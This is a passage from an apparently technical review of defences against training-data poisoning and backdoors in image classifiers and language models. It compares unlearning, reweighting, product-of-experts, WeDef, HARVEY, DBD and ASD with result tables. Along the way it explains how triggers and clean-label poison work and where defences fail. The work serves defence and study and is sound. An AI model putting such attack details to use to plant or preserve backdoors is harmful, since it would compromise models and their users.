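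On interclass confusion, the method didn't help at all. Goel and colleagues suspected that a backdoor depends on a few weights that connect the trigger with the wrong label, while confusion between cats and dogs is spread across many weights that also do useful work. They checked by plotting the importance ratio for every weight. With the backdoor, a few weights had extreme ratios, around 800, whereas with class confusion the highest was below 200. That fits the explanation, and it also fits the dedicated filters and neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their backdoored networks. It is still only one simple trigger, a fixed white patch. An attacker who could spread a backdoor over weights that the model needs for ordinary inputs would leave dampening without a good target. (A later method, REM, avoids the search by steering what flagged examples teach into chosen parameters during training.)

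### Doing less damage

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, tried to keep the benefit of dampening without the loss of accuracy. They attribute most of the damage to bad estimates. If a weight's estimated importance to the whole dataset is wrongly close to zero, the ratio becomes huge and the method shrinks a weight the model needs.

Their first change is a different measure of importance. For each example they take the length of the model's output vector and ask how much a small change in a weight would alter it:

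$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \lVert f(x_k;\theta)\rVert_2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

An earlier variant used the square of the length. Squaring produces more extreme values, and extreme values are what cause the bad ratios.

The other change is an automatic search for $\alpha$. It starts with a threshold so high that almost nothing changes, then lowers it step by step. After each step it checks how often the model still gives the known poisoned images their false label, and it stops when that rate has fallen to 20% of its starting value. Pushing the rate to zero would damage the model, because in a ten-class dataset about a tenth of the poisoned images belonged to the target class to begin with, so their "false" label is correct. Accuracy on the rest of the training data is not a reliable way to decide when to stop, because that data includes the missed poison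 with its false labels, so a successful repair lowers that accuracy too.

Schoepf and colleagues reran the CIFAR part of the benchmark with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images, and again varied the known share from 10% to 100%. They report *poison healed*, which is accuracy on triggered test images as a percentage of what retraining achieves when it has removed all the poison. An untreated model scores 18%, not zero. These are averages over all the conditions:

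| Method | Poison healed | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 18.2% | 0 points |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | none |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.4% | 5.7 points |
| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4 points |

When the defender knew only one poisoned image, Potion healed 68% of the poison, though results varied widely between conditions, and the original method had no effect. So recall hardly matters when the trigger is a fixed patch in a fixed corner.

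Other triggers were harder. The team fine-tuned a Vision Transformer, a more modern kind of image model, on poisoned ImageNet data with 1,000 classes. The triggers were the white patch, a patch in a random corner, and a faint wave pattern over the whole picture.

| Trigger, ImageNet | No treatment | Retraining | Potion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 11.0% | 39.8% | 70.8% |
| Wave pattern | 43.9% | 65.1% | 68.0% |
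| Moving patch | 53.8% | 70.6% | 96.9% |

Against the wave pattern, the gap between Potion and retraining is much smaller than the variation between conditions, so there's no good evidence that unlearning helped more than deletion. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that a trigger blended into the whole image is harder to separate from what the model needs. Two of these backdoors are also a weaker test, because the model's high scores without treatment show that it had learned them only partly. When the defender knew only one image with the moving patch, no method removed the backdoor.

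The ranking reverses when the defender knows all the poison. On the CIFAR datasets, retraining then healed essentially 100% and Potion 94.5%. The remaining few per cent could matter a great deal if the backdoor runs commands or unlocks doors. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, also assumes that the defender has found all the poison, and it finds that success still varies a lot with the attack and the setting. Similarly, according to a study that Li, Li and colleagues (2024) cite in *Delta-Influence*, only retraining on data with all the poison taken out removed the effect of Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes a model misclassify chosen test images.

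A more recent method combines weight editing with further training. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, take one step of gradient ascent on the known poison, reset the weights that seem to fit it best to fresh starting values, and then fine-tune on the remaining data. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, this gave high corrected accuracy at every known share tested, down to ten images. Fine-tuning could have brought the backdoor back, since the missed poison was still in the data, but at most 90 poisoned images were left in this test. The result would be more convincing with 500 or 1,000.

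### Language models without their training data

The experiments so far all concern images. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models, but for a defender who has downloaded a model that may already contain a backdoor, has a small set of clean examples, and has no access to the training data. The detector therefore looks for triggers in the inputs the model receives rather than for poison in a training set.

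It gives each input two scores. One is the distance between the model's internal features for that input and the features of known clean text, in the three layers that separate the classes best. The other measures whether the changes from layer to layer all point in one direction. The defender takes a weighted sum of the two scores and sets the threshold so that about 5% of clean validation inputs exceed it.

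For unlearning, the backdoored model serves as a teacher and a copy of it as the student. The student's original weights stay frozen, and only small added matrices (LoRA adapters) change. The loss is

$$L = -\lambda_{\text{asr}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_{\text{student}}(x')\,\|\,M_{\text{teacher}}(x')\big) + \lambda_{\text{acc}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(M_{\text{student}}(x), y\big)$$

where $x'$ is a flagged input and $x$ a clean one with its correct label $y$. The first term rewards the student for disagreeing with the teacher about flagged inputs, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measuring the disagreement. The second is ordinary cross-entropy training on clean examples. Both are necessary. Without the first, attack success hardly changed, and without the second, the backdoor disappeared but clean accuracy collapsed.

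The DUP experiments cover four attacks on each of four models, from the older BERT to Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that the models classify as positive or negative, attack success after unlearning was at most 5.8% in all 16 combinations and below 1.5% in all eight with Llama or Qwen. Clean accuracy was mostly around 90%, but only about 84% for Qwen after two of the attacks.

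DUP's developers did not vary recall as a separate factor, but it differed by accident because their detector found some attacks harder than others:

| Model and attack | Recall | Attack success after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, inserted sentence | 100% | 0.2% |
| BERT, inserted rare word | 100% | 1.6% |
| BERT, biblical style | 68% | 5.8% |
| BERT, fixed sentence structure | 56% | 5.5% |
| Llama, inserted rare word | 68% | 1.4% |
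| Llama, fixed sentence structure | 76% | 0.7% |

The method still worked when the detector missed a third or more of the triggered inputs. On BERT, the two attacks with low recall left more of the backdoor behind, but they are also the two subtle attacks, so recall may not be the cause. None of these experiments tested 10% recall, the level at which dampening still worked on images. The setting is also easier in one respect, because the defender never trains on the original data, so any poison in it cannot reinforce the backdoor.

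### What a false alarm does

Goel and colleagues list false positives as an open problem, and Schoepf and colleagues also assume that every known example is poisoned. In practice, some flagged examples will be clean, and how much damage they cause depends on the unlearning method.

Gradient ascent on a clean example teaches the model to give it a wrong label. Li and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning on data with no poison, so every isolated example was a false alarm. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on a set of traffic signs and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset. These losses are small, probably because the other 99% of the data teaches the correct labels at the same time and the learning rate is very low. They may understate the harm, because the defended models trained partly on randomly cropped and flipped images, which tends to raise accuracy, and the undefended ones did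 not. Isolating more of the data lowered clean accuracy further, and Li and colleagues recommend isolating less than about 5%.

With dampening, false alarms blur the picture of which weights matter to the poison. Importance is an average over the flagged examples, so at precision $p$ the ratio that the defender measures for a given weight is

$$r = p\,r_{\text{poison}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{clean}}$$

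where $r_{\text{poison}}$ and $r_{\text{clean}}$ are the ratios that the poisoned and the clean flagged examples would give separately. Take a weight that is 100 times as important to the poison as to the whole dataset, and about as important to the false alarms as to any other clean data. With perfect precision the ratio is 100, but at the 14% precision of the confusion table it is only about 15. If the threshold $\alpha$ is 50, the method now leaves the backdoor's weight alone. The defender can lower the threshold, but will then start shrinking weights that the model needs. It is worse still if the false alarms are similar to each other, as when TraceGuard's fell much more heavily on one source than on another. Weights that serve the first source would then have high ratios themselves, and the method would treat them as part of the backdoor.

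*Delta-Influence* compares unlearning methods on training examples flagged by several real detectors, using image attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Scrub and Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the attack when the flags were reasonably accurate, but they lost a lot of clean accuracy when many flagged examples were clean. Retraining and fine-tuning without the flagged examples worked well despite false alarms and gave the best results overall. These results seem to contradict those of Goel and colleagues because the detectors differ. The *Delta-Influence* detector starts from a test input on which the attack has visibly worked and traces it back to the training examples responsible, which evidently finds enough of the poison for deletion to succeed.

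So the better choice depends on which error the detector makes. If it flags nearly all the poison but also many clean examples, deletion is safer. If it flags only a little of the poison but almost no clean examples, unlearning can work where deletion does nothing. A detector that misses most of the poison and flags many clean examples is of little use to either method, although the defender can often trade recall for precision with a stricter threshold.

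Precision can also be much lower in practice than in an experiment. Averaged over all its tests, the DUP detector caught about 94% of triggered inputs and flagged about 6% of clean ones. If one input in a thousand carried the trigger, fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs would contain it, and the unlearning loss would mostly train the model to change its answers on ordinary text. People could check the flagged examples first, which is feasible for 50 images or sentences. Checking should work for a visible patch or an odd inserted word, but much less well for clean-label poison, because professional annotators have missed most of it.

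## Weighting examples by the probability that they are poisoned

The most literal form of noise-aware training treats a flag as a probability that the example is poisoned, and gives the example less weight in training the higher that probability is. Deletion and unlearning instead treat every flagged example as poisoned. Weighting discards nothing, so a clean example flagged by mistake loses only part of its influence.

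### From a flag to a weight

Let $p_i$ be the probability that example $i$ is poisoned, given what the detector reported about it. The weighted loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

This is the noise-aware risk from data programming with one of its two terms missing, because the model should learn the label of a clean example but has nothing to learn from a poisoned one.

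Bayes' rule supplies $p_i$. For a flagged example it is just the detector's precision, about 0.14 in the confusion table. For an unflagged one, with $\pi$, $r$ and $q$ again standing for the poisoned share, recall and the false positive rate, it is

$$p_{\text{unflagged}} = \frac{(1-r)\pi}{(1-r)\pi+(1-q)(1-\pi)}$$

which comes to about 0.002.

| | Weight of each example | Poisoned examples and their total weight | Clean examples and their total weight |
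|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.861 | 800 → 689 | 4,950 → 4,261 |
| Unflagged | 0.998 | 200 → 200 | 94,050 → 93,850 |
| Total | | 1,000 → 888 | 99,000 → 98,112 |

Weighting leaves the poison with about 89% of its weight, compared with 20% under plain deletion, and leaves the clean data with 99% instead of 95%. In the GraCeFul experiments, deleting half of the poison hardly weakened the backdoor, so removing about 11% of the poison's weight would probably do nothing. A reduced but positive weight also only makes the network learn an example more slowly. A network large enough to fit all of its training data can still fit the down-weighted examples eventually.

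When the probabilities are correct, the expected weight taken from clean examples equals the expected weight left on poisoned ones, because both are the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Here both are 888, which is a poor balance because the two errors do unequal harm. Losing 888 of 99,000 clean examples is trivial, while 888 poisoned examples are more than three times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor a language model. The weighting does not account for this difference in harm because it depends only on how likely each example is to be poisoned.

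A defender can reduce the weight of flagged examples further, for instance by pretending that 10% of the data is poisoned. A flagged example then has $p \approx 0.64$, and about half of the poison's weight remains. Giving flagged examples zero weight is the same as deleting them, and giving them negative weight is the gradient ascent used in unlearning. With a yes-or-no flag, no choice of non-negative weights gives poison a smaller share of the total weight than deletion, because the flag doesn't distinguish the 200 missed poisoned examples from the 94,050 unflagged clean ones.

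Continuous scores help more than a binary flag. Suppose that half of the 800 caught examples have scores that only 0.05% of clean examples reach. Those 400 get $p \approx 0.89$ and lose most of their weight, and the share of the poisoned examples' total weight that remains falls from 89% to 61%. But when 1% of the data is poisoned, a score must be about 900 times as common among poisoned examples as among clean ones for $p$ to reach 0.9, and the flag in the table is only 16 times as common.

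### Why methods for random label noise do not carry over

A dirty-label poisoned example has a wrong label, and many methods exist for training on data with wrong labels, but most of them assume that the mistakes are random. If annotators mislabel pictures at random, nothing in a picture predicts its wrong label, so a network can fit the mistakes only by memorising them one at a time, which usually happens late in training. A high loss early in training is therefore a sign of a wrong label, and a common remedy is to trust the examples with low loss.

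Backdoor poison is consistent. One rule, from trigger to target label, fits all of it, and networks often learn that rule within the first few passes. Trusting low-loss examples then means trusting the poison. (Anti-Backdoor Learning uses the same signal the other way round and treats low loss as suspicious.)

A loss designed for noisy labels shows the problem in a formula. Symmetric cross-entropy adds to the usual loss a second term, *reverse cross-entropy*, which for an example with label $y$ simplifies to

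$$L_{\text{RCE}} = C\,(1-p(y\mid x))$$

where $C$ is a constant. Because this term can never exceed $C$, one badly mislabelled example can't dominate training. But a network that has learned the backdoor gives the attacker's label a probability near 1, so the term is close to zero and the poison looks like the best-labelled data in the set.

An earlier defence called DBD splits data with this loss. It first learns image features without labels, then trains only the final layer on the labels, and treats the half of the data with the higher loss as suspect. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports tests of DBD against six attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For every attack, over 95% of the poison ended up in the half that DBD treated as clean, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. The developers of a rival method ran these tests with DBD's default settings,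 so careful tuning might have given a better result.

An attack made only of wrong labels can still behave differently from random label noise. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) study FLIP, an attack that changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 but no training images. The attacker chooses the changes so that a network trained on the altered labels develops much like one trained on images with a trigger. After training, the network gives the attacker's label to 99.7% of triggered test images from the chosen class. There is no reason to expect this effect from changing the same number of labels at random.

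Dey and Islam also compared their check with Confident Learning, a method for finding mislabelled examples. For two of the four pairs of classes they attacked, Confident Learning was better at ranking wrong labels above right ones. Yet after deletion and retraining, the attack succeeded more than twice as often with Confident Learning as with their check. A method can therefore find more of the wrong labels and still leave the ones that matter to the attack.

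### Letting a weak model absorb the shortcut

Reweighting works in at least one form, in which the weights come from a second model trained alongside the first. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) call their version Denoised Product of Experts in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*. They use the first few layers of a language model as a weak "trigger-only" model and train it together with the full model. The weak model has too little capacity to learn the task well, but enough to learn that a certain word predicts a certain label.

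For example $i$, let $p_i$ now stand for the main model's probabilities over the classes, and $b_i$ for the weak model's. The combined prediction and the loss are

$$\hat p_i = \operatorname{softmax}(\log p_i + \beta \log b_i), \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \hat p_{i,y_i}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the weak model counts. Training updates both models, and at deployment the developer keeps only the main one.

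The combination works as a weight because each example pushes the main model in proportion to the gap between $\hat p_i$ and the label. Suppose a two-class task has $\beta = 1$ and the main model gives each class a probability of 0.5. If the weak model does the same, the combined probability of the label is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. If the weak model detects the trigger and gives the label 0.99, the combined probability is also 0.99 and the error is only 0.01, so the poisoned example pushes the main model one fiftieth as hard. By comparison, the calibrated weight in the confusion table reduced a flagged example's push by only 14%.

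Researchers first used this product to stop models from relying on misleading superficial cues in correctly labelled examples. Poisoned examples have wrong labels, which still have some influence on the main model whenever the weak model is unsure. Liu and colleagues therefore add a denoising step and compare four versions of it. Explicit reweighting gives less weight to examples the weak model is very confident about. R-Drop runs each example through the main model twice, with different units randomly switched off, and penalises differences between the two outputs. The other two are label smoothing, which makes the training labels less absolute, and symmetric cross-entropy.

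They fine-tuned BERT on three text-classification tasks. In the hardest attack, 20% of the training data carried one of three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence or an unusual sentence structure. These are the attack success rates:

| Task | No defence | Trained on clean data only | Product alone | Product with reweighting | Product with R-Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 96.8% | 20.6% | 28.4% | 20.0% | 12.7% |
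| Offensive tweets (OffensEval) | 98.9% | 4.9% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| News topics (AG News) | 99.9% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

A model trained on clean data still has a nonzero attack success rate because any classifier sometimes picks the target class by mistake. Most of the protection comes from the product. Across all 12 combinations of task and attack, adding explicit reweighting lowered attack success in seven and raised it in five. Clean accuracy rose in ten of the 12, for example from 89.8% to 94.3% on AG News with the mixed triggers, so even here, down-weighting suspected poison mainly helps the model on ordinary inputs.

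The method also worked on Llama-2-7B. Attack success with R-Drop was between 0% and 20% over eight tests, compared with at least 92% without a defence. On unpoisoned data, the product with reweighting changed BERT's clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

A defender has no clean data for choosing $\beta$ and the other settings, so Liu and colleagues build a substitute from the training data. They collect examples on which the weak model has very high confidence and the main model very low confidence, and treat them as probable poison. Under a good setting, the main model predicts something other than the given labels on these examples but still does well on examples with the opposite pattern. The set of probable poison has low recall by design, which is harmless because the set is used only to compare settings.

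All of these tests fine-tuned a language model already pretrained on other data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, argue that pretraining makes the problem easier. In an image network pretrained on clean photographs, poisoned examples formed a fairly separate cluster, but in a network starting from random weights they were mixed in with clean ones. The paper's version for training from scratch replaces the weak model with a small side branch and the product with a weighted average.

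With fixed weights, the defense either lost clean accuracy or failed to stop the attack. On CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack, equal weights gave an attack success rate of 0% but a clean accuracy of only 82%. With 0.9 of the weight on the main branch, accuracy rose to 89% but attack success rose to 92%. Weights that vary by example, giving more to whichever branch is less certain, gave an attack success rate of 0% and a clean accuracy of about 90%. These weights also needed four additional losses that push the branches apart. Without those losses, average attack success over five attacks was 91%.

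### Revising the flags with a classifier that never saw the labels

Another way to improve weak flags is to update them during training. *WeDef* (Jin, Wang and Shang, 2022) starts with a classifier that doesn't use the dataset's labels, so the attacker's labels can't influence it. The user supplies either two typical words for each class, such as "good" for positive reviews, or the class names, and the classifier learns from these and the unlabelled texts. An example counts as reliable if the classifier's prediction matches its label in the dataset, and as unreliable otherwise.

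This amounts to a mediocre detector. Suppose there are two classes, 5% of the examples are poisoned, and the weak classifier is right 80% of the time. The detector then flags 80% of the poisoned examples and 20% of the clean ones. The reliable set contains 77% of the original examples and is 1.3% poisoned, while about one in six unreliable examples is poisoned. The clean texts that are wrongly flagged are mostly the hard ones, which are needed to train the final model.

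WeDef tries to recover them in two steps. First, it trains a simple classifier on the reliable set and its labels, then moves unreliable examples into that set if the classifier predicts their given labels. It does this twice. Second, it trains a separate poison classifier to distinguish the remaining unreliable examples from the initially reliable ones, and the final model trains on the examples this classifier identifies as clean.

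The first step lets poison back in. Jin and colleagues measured attack success on SST-2 for models trained on the data as it stood at different points:

| Weak classifier | Trigger | First split only | After two rounds of refinement | After refinement and the poison classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words per class | Word | 20.8% | 41.1% | 19.6% |
| Two words per class | Sentence | 25.6% | 62.9% | 12.1% |
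| Two words per class | Sentence structure | 50.0% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Class names | Word | 4.3% | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| Class names | Sentence | 6.2% | 28.3% | 8.5% |
| Class names | Sentence structure | 15.1% | 39.9% | 17.2% |

Refinement made the backdoor stronger in all six cases. The new classifier trains on the dataset's labels, including those of the poison that the first split missed, so it partly learns the link between trigger and target. It then predicts the attacker's labels for more of the flagged poison, which removes the flag from those examples. The poison classifier undoes most of this damage because it detects features that the unreliable texts share, often including the trigger. Skipping refinement and using only the poison classifier lowered attack success in five of the six cases, but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 to 3.5 points.

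Dey and Islam measured the same weakness in isolation. Their check counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours carry a different label from it. They ran it on FLIP several times, changing only the network whose features determine which images count as neighbours, and scored it by how often it ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. For dogs relabelled as cats, the score was 0.546, barely better than chance, with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels. With features from DINOv2, a public image model that never saw those labels, it was 0.967. When the first network was trained on correct labels instead, the score was 0.995, so the problem is fitting the labels being checked rather than training on labels in general.

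When it started from class names, the full WeDef method kept attack success at or below about 20% across all three datasets and all three kinds of trigger, close to the rate for a model trained only on clean data. The two-word version was much less reliable. On AG News with sentence triggers, it removed about 96% of the 6,000 poisoned articles, but the attack still succeeded 89% of the time with the roughly 255 that remained. The class-name version left about 75 poisoned articles, and the attack succeeded 5% of the time.

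The number of poisoned articles left doesn't fully explain the success rate, however. Before any cleaning, the two-word split left nearly 1,500 of them, yet the success rate was lower, at 57%. Those articles had already looked like technology news to the weak classifier, so the final model could perhaps fit their labels with less reliance on the trigger.

WeDef does not defend against clean-label attacks. The poisoned examples in these attacks have correct labels, so a good independent classifier predicts the same labels and WeDef treats the examples as reliable.

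### Training a model to be as backdoored as possible

HARVEY, the method proposed in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, revises its flags in the opposite direction. Instead of improving a model of the clean task, it trains one that knows the backdoor and little else, on the grounds that the backdoor is easier to learn. It has four stages:

1. Train an ordinary model on all the data for 20 passes. Call the half with the lowest reverse cross-entropy suspect and the other half clean.
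2. Train a new reference model for 20 rounds. In each round, it trains on the current suspect examples for ten passes, then unlearns the supposedly clean ones for one pass. Any example in the whole dataset whose label now gets more than 50% probability becomes suspect, and the half of these with the lowest loss form the training set for the next round.
3. Go through the final suspect set again with the reference model from the *first* round, and return the examples to which it assigns a high loss.
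4. Train the final model from scratch on everything that is not suspect.

The 50% rule is the same as a threshold of $C/2$ on the reverse cross-entropy. While learning the suspect examples, HARVEY uses the local gradient ascent from Anti-Backdoor Learning, with a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.5, to avoid memorising the clean images among them.

These are the results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the data, except in the clean-label attack, where they made up 5%. Every attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time without a defence.

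| Attack | Precision | Recall | Missed poison (approx.) | Attack success | Clean accuracy, undefended → HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 56% | 100.0% | 0 | 0.6% | 93.8% → 93.3% |
| Trojan | 75% | 99.8% | 9 | 0.9% | 93.6% → 94.0% |
| Blend | 70% | 100.0% | 0 | 0.6% | 94.0% → 93.4% |
| Clean-label | 61% | 99.9% | 2 | 0.5% | 94.3% → 93.5% |
| IAB (a different trigger in each image) | 68% | 100.0% | 0 | 0.8% | 93.6% → 93.1% |
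| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 67% | 98.5% | 73 | 1.2% | 93.4% → 93.6% |

Average attack success with HARVEY was 0.9%, against 11% for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 73% for DBD in the same tests. Between a quarter and nearly half of the images it flagged were clean. In the BadNets case, HARVEY discarded almost 4,000 of the 45,000 clean photographs, but clean accuracy fell by only half a point. Training with HARVEY took a little under twice as long as ordinary training. On a dataset with no poison, it lowered accuracy by 0.1 points with ResNet-18 and 0.9 points with a smaller network.

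Repeated revision probably works better in HARVEY than in WeDef because their mistakes end up in different sets. HARVEY's early mistakes are mostly clean images in the suspect set. Because these images share no trigger, a model trained on that set learns them more slowly than the poisoned ones, and the next round can move them out. WeDef's harmful mistakes are poisoned texts in the reliable set. A model trained on that set easily learns their shared trigger and classifies more texts like them as reliable, so the error grows.

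HARVEY also has an entrenched error that fits this pattern. Clean images of the attacker's target class have the same label as the poison. A reference model that predicts "aeroplane" for almost every image therefore gives real aeroplanes a low loss too, and by the last round most of them are in the suspect set. For this reason, the third stage goes back to the first reference model, which learned enough about ordinary images to tell real aeroplanes from poison. Using a later model for this stage lowered clean accuracy.

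Unlearning can also reinforce a detection error. Raising the threshold for local gradient ascent from 0.01 to 0.02 made the reference model learn the varied triggers of IAB and WaNet less well. Some of the poisoned examples then ended up in the supposedly clean set, and unlearning them in the next step made them look even cleaner. Without the unlearning step, however, clean accuracy against WaNet fell from 94% to 81%, and attack success rose from 1% to 8%.

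HARVEY was also tested against an attacker who replaces many clean images with copies of a single one as a decoy, because the copies are as easy to learn as the poison. Attack success stayed below 3%, but clean accuracy fell to 88–92%, partly because the dataset contained fewer different images. A more promising attack would use poison that is hard to learn. The first stage would then put most of the poison in the clean half, and the reference model would start by unlearning the backdoor it is supposed to find.

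## Withholding or replacing the outputs of flagged examples

A backdoor depends on a link between a trigger and an output. The trainer can break that link in a flagged example by keeping the input and withholding or replacing only the output. A correctly flagged example then no longer teaches the attacker's behaviour, and the model still learns from the input of a wrongly flagged one, often with a new output about as good as the original. Deleting flagged examples would lose all 4,950 false alarms in the confusion table, while withholding would lose only their outputs.

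This is fairly easy for image classifiers, because semi-supervised learning already offers ways to train on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images. The loss has two parts:

$$L = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{trusted}}}\ell_s(f(x),y) + \lambda\sum_{x\in D_{\text{withheld}}}\ell_u(f(x))$$

The first part is ordinary training on the trusted labels, and the second uses the model's own guesses. In MixMatch, a common version, the model classifies several randomly altered copies of an unlabelled image. MixMatch averages these predictions, sharpens the average and trains the model to predict the result. With a typical setting, sharpening turns a guess of 60% dog and 40% cat into about 69% and 31%.

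The model therefore writes a replacement for each withheld label. If it hasn't learned the backdoor, it will probably label an image of a dog that contains the trigger as a dog. If it has, it will give the image the attacker's label again, and flagging the example will have had no effect.

### Learning features without labels

DBD (Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense), which did badly in the HARVEY tests, tries to keep the model from learning the backdoor before the defense starts guessing which examples are poisoned. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides training into three stages. The first hides all the labels and trains the network to give similar features to differently cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of the same image. The second freezes those features and trains only the final layers for ten passes on all the labels, including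 the attacker's. In the third, only the half of the data with the lowest loss keeps its labels, and the whole network trains on both halves with MixMatch. DBD chooses the trusted half again after every pass.

In a network trained normally, poisoned images form their own cluster. The first stage trains without labels, so they instead lie near other images of their true class. A dog image that contains the trigger and is labelled "cat" is then surrounded by dogs labelled "dog", so its label looks like an ordinary mistake and its loss is high. A loss designed for random label noise can therefore be useful here, although it fails once a network has learned the backdoor.

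Huang and colleagues tested variants of DBD on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 5% of the data, or 2.5% for the label-consistent attack, which is a clean-label attack. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Training | BadNets | Blend | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.9% / 100% | 94.1% / 98.3% | 94.8% / 99.2% | 94.3% / 98.6% |
| DBD, but with features learned from the labels | 93.7% / 100% | 93.5% / 99.9% | 90.7% / 98.5% | 81.9% / 98.4% |
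| Label-free features, final layers trained on all labels | 82.3% / 5.1% | 82.3% / 6.2% | 81.8% / 5.4% | 81.2% / 7.1% |
| The same, then final layers trained on the trusted half only | 78.9% / 4.0% | 78.8% / 3.7% | 77.4% / 1.4% | 78.5% / 5.9% |
| Full DBD | 92.4% / 1.0% | 92.2% / 1.7% | 91.5% / 0.3% | 91.2% / 0.4% |

The effect of withholding labels depends heavily on the features. In the second row, the features came from ordinary training on the poisoned labels, and withholding half of the labels afterwards had almost no effect on the backdoor.

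DBD also tolerates many false alarms. At 5% poison, CIFAR-10 has 2,500 poisoned images and 47,500 clean ones. Even if all the poisoned images land in the withheld half, so do 22,500 clean ones, giving a false positive rate of 47% and a precision of 10%. The full method still lost only two to three and a half percentage points of clean accuracy in these tests. Discarding the withheld half (fourth row) gave much lower accuracy, but comparing that result with the full method exaggerates the benefit of keeping the images, because the full method also retrains the whole network. The difference between the third and fourth rows, about three to four points, is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost by discarding the images.

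The defence still worked with 20% of the data poisoned. But Huang and colleagues excluded attacks on label-free training itself, and their second stage still uses every poisoned label, though only to train the final layers.

### Growing the trusted set from a few clean images

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) attributes several failures of DBD to that second stage. Its alternative, ASD, starts with ten images per class that the defender knows are clean and withholds the labels of all other images.

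For the first 60 passes, ASD adds ten images per class to the trusted set every five passes. It picks the images with the lowest loss in each class, so that no class drops out while the set is small. For the next 30 passes, it trusts the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss.

By then, many of the remaining clean images are ones the model finds difficult, and their loss is as high as that of the poison. To separate the two, ASD makes a temporary copy of the model and trains its last three layers on all the data, with all the labels, for one pass. It then measures how far each example's loss fell:

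$$\Delta_i = \ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)-\ell(f_{\theta'}(x_i),y_i)$$

where $\theta'$ is the copy's weights. The copy learns the backdoor quickly, so $\Delta_i$ is large for poison. Difficult clean images take longer to learn, so theirs is small, and ASD adds the images with the smallest values to the trusted set. It throws the copy away each time, so the main model never trains on those labels. Without this final stage, clean accuracy reached only about 80% in tests on CIFAR-10.

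Gao and colleagues compared the two defences, DBD and ASD, on six attacks with the same settings. The Refool attack uses a reflection as its trigger, and CLB is the label-consistent attack. Each cell gives attack success with DBD, then with ASD.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.8% / 1.2% | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| Blend | 0.7% / 1.6% | 99.9% / 0.3% | 100% / 0.2% |
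| WaNet | 0% / 1.7% | 0% / 0.3% | 9.8% / 0.8% |
| IAB | 100% / 1.3% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0.5% |
| Refool | 0.5% / 0% | 0.4% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
| CLB | 0.1% / 0.9% | 0.3% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

DBD removed the backdoor almost completely in most cases and not at all in four, and the failures are hard to predict. Huang and colleagues had measured an attack success rate of only 0.2% for Blend on their own ImageNet subset, with random noise as the trigger, whereas Gao and colleagues measured 100%. One would expect this all-or-nothing pattern when a model guesses its own labels. If a few poisoned images keep their labels, the model starts to learn the trigger, its loss on other poisoned images falls, and more of them join the trusted half.

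ASD had no such failures in this comparison. Its average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.3%, compared with 91.5% for DBD and 94.2% without a defence. ASD took under three hours to train on CIFAR-10, while DBD took nearly 13 and Anti-Backdoor Learning took less than one.

Both teams also tested against attackers who know the defence and optimise the trigger to defeat it. Attack success stayed at about 1% in each case, probably because the attacker had to design the trigger on a different network from the one the defender trained. Abad and colleagues found that researchers rarely test defences against such attackers or against clean-label attacks, and that over 73% of defences had been evaluated on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10.

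### How many mistakes the trusted set can absorb

The most direct test of errors in the split concerns ASD's 100 starting images. Gao and colleagues deliberately included up to four poisoned ones and measured attack success on CIFAR-10:

| Poisoned images among the 100 | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | CLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
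| 3 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 99.9% | 5.4% | 98.9% |

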